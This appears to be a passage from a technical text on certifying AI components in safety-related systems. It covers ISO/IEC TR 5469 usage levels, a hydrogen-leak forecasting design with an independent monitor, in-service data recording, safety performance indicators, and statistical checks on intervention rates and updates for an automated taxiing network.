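ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems across industries. As a technical report, it gives advice and sets no requirements. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin explain its scheme and apply it to a real design problem in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when they wrote.

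The report classifies each use of AI by its influence on safety. At usage level A1, AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system. At level D, it has no part in the safety function and is sufficiently separated from it. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety methods can fully cover its development and review.
- Class II: they can do so only in part.
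- Class III: they cannot do so.

The report offers three architectural patterns that developers can combine: a backup function without AI, a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe set of actions, and several models whose outputs are merged or put to a vote.

Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations between 4% and 75% in air, and a leak in an enclosed space below deck is hard to notice. An emergency shutdown closes the valves when the concentration reaches the lower limit. Shutdowns are costly and disruptive, so the AI system forecasts how a leak will spread and gives operators time to act before one is needed. The data pass through the system as follows:

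1. An input guard checks the format, range and integrity of the sensor readings.
2. A group of small neural networks estimates how fast hydrogen is escaping.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, forecasts the concentration at different places.
4. An independent monitor observes the inputs and the AI system's internal workings, looking for unfamiliar data and unusual behaviour.
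5. A voting component combines the AI outputs before passing them on.
6. An operator in the control room receives the monitor's findings and can override the AI system.

The emergency shutdown runs separately on conventional logic, so it should still close the valves at the limit if the forecast wrongly indicates that conditions are safe. If the input guard or the monitor fails, it may prompt unnecessary action but cannot disable the shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues therefore place the AI system at usage level D, which lets them use it without proving that its forecasts are reliable enough for a safety function.

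This separation is incomplete when the AI system and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors. A sensor that reads too low could both make the forecast too optimistic and delay the shutdown, so the sensors need redundancy and regular checks.

The prediction results come from an open dataset of hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, not from a ship. The average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018. If that is a fraction of the air's volume, it equals 1.8 percentage points, which is large compared with a limit of 4%. Operators would therefore need the uncertainty range as well as the forecast. The results provide no evidence of how often the guard or the monitor would detect a bad forecast. Flehmig and colleagues also left out the component that would update the AI system when conditions change.

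### Records from service

Every approval depends on assumptions that may stop being true. Airports repaint markings and replace lights, and camera lenses age. The nuclear regulators distinguish data drift, in which operational data stop resembling the original data, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the thing it models. New runway lights that change how the images look would cause data drift. Moving the painted centreline would cause model drift in a network that had learned its old position relative to the runway edge.

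EASA's Concept Paper asks developers to decide before approval which data to record and how to judge them. They must define measurements, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. Operators need these records to manage daily safety, developers to assess the design, and accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. An aircraft also needs a recorder that survives a crash, for the investigators' use.

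For each departure from expected behaviour, EASA wants enough information to determine what happened, when and how severely, including the inputs and outputs during the event and, as far as possible, before it. Recording image inputs takes a lot of storage. Each image used by the larger TaxiNet network contains 216,000 values. At one byte per value and ten images a second, a three-minute run produces about 390 MB before compression, and 2,000 runs produce about 780 GB. A practical compromise is to keep the last 30 seconds (65 MB) in temporary memory and save them whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

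Saving only the alarms would hide the errors that the monitor misses. The developer should also save a random sample of ordinary runs and have people or a more accurate positioning system check them afterwards.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety argument while the system is in service. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses the term in this sense. The indicators for the taxiing aircraft might be the following:

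| Claim in the safety argument | Indicator | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 1.8 m/s² | Deceleration in each emergency stop | Any stop falls below 1.8 m/s² |
| The monitor acts early enough | Distance left to the limit after each stop | Any distance is below 0.5 m |
| The network has no steady error | Average difference from GPS across the fleet | The monthly average exceeds 0.1 m |
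| Interventions remain rare | Interventions per 1,000 runs | There are more than 18 in a month |

An indicator can give a warning when no one was in danger. An aircraft that decelerates at only 1.7 m/s² in one stop may still have stopped well inside its limit. But the monitor's threshold was calculated for better brakes, so every aircraft with that threshold may have less room than its designers intended.

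Fleet data can also reveal changes too small for any single aircraft to detect. Suppose the network develops a steady error of 0.1 m. On one aircraft, the comparison with GPS described earlier, with its standard deviation of 0.5 m and threshold of 1.5 m, will hardly ever respond to the change. If engineers take one comparison from each of 2,000 runs, and the random errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only

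$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2000}}\approx 0.011\ \text{m}$$

The 0.1 m error is about nine times larger, so it stands out. Averaging more runs would not reveal an error that GPS shares.

### A rising intervention rate

A slow increase in successful interventions is easy to overlook. Suppose a fleet of 20 aircraft uses the AI component and monitor from the previous section, and each aircraft makes 100 taxi runs a month. At their error and alarm rates, the fleet's 2,000 monthly runs would produce about 22 interventions, of which about 2 would be genuine and 20 false.

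Over six months, the number rises as follows.

| Month | Interventions in the fleet | Average per aircraft | Running total of excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 35 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.0 | 29 |

Every intervention ends with the aircraft safely on the runway, so there is no accident to investigate. A crew that experiences two interventions in a month instead of one has no reason to suspect a trend.

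The fleet total gives engineers more data. If interventions occur independently at the original rate, the monthly number has a standard deviation of √22, or about 4.7. A threshold three standard deviations above the average is 36. The total would exceed that by chance only about once in 460 months, so the 40 interventions in month 6 warrant an investigation.

The last column shows a method that responds sooner. Each month, engineers add the number of interventions above 26 to a running total, or subtract the number below 26, without letting the total fall below zero. The total therefore stays low through small fluctuations but climbs during a lasting increase. If engineers investigate when it reaches 15, they act in month 5, and random variation would trigger this rule about as rarely as the first one.

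The number of interventions alone does not show how serious the problem is. Suppose all 18 additional interventions in month 6 are false alarms, perhaps because ageing lenses make the images look unfamiliar. The network still makes about two dangerous errors a month and the monitor still misses one about every ten months, so the false alarms have delayed the fleet but made it little less safe.

Now suppose that all 18 respond to genuine errors. The network is then making about 21 dangerous errors a month, and a monitor with 95% coverage misses about one of them. The risk has increased tenfold, although the number of interventions has less than doubled. To find out which case applies, engineers have to review the recorded interventions and check whether each aircraft was heading for the edge. Until they know, the operator can reduce taxi speeds or suspend automated taxiing at the airports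 where the increase is concentrated.

### Checks after an update

Retraining may remove the cause of such a trend, but it also produces a different network. The nuclear regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the new data too closely, and that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete. They make a similar point about moving a model to a new setting. For example, a vision system that detects fire in an auxiliary building may not work in a room that contains safety equipment, because its development did not cover the conditions there.

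F3269 makes it easier to upgrade the primary function after certification, as long as the assumptions behind the monitor still hold. EASA expects that companies may need new criteria for classifying AI-related changes to an approved design.

At this stage, engineers can run the new network on images recorded in service, using those from past interventions to check whether the old errors have gone and those from ordinary runs to look for new ones. However, a recording cannot show where the aircraft would have gone under the new network's steering. That requires a simulator or a trial in which the new network controls the aircraft with its monitor active.

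Operators can then introduce the update on a few aircraft first, but they have to wait long enough to detect a change in the intervention rate. If two of the 20 aircraft receive it, they would have about 2.2 interventions a month between them at the old rate and about 4.4 at twice that rate. They would have five or more in the first month 7% of the time if the rate had not changed, and only 45% of the time if it had doubled. After six months, the expected totals are about 13 and 26, which are much easier to tell apart.

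During this period, the developer should leave the monitor's thresholds unchanged. If the update also makes the monitor less sensitive, interventions may become rarer even though the network makes as many dangerous errors as before.
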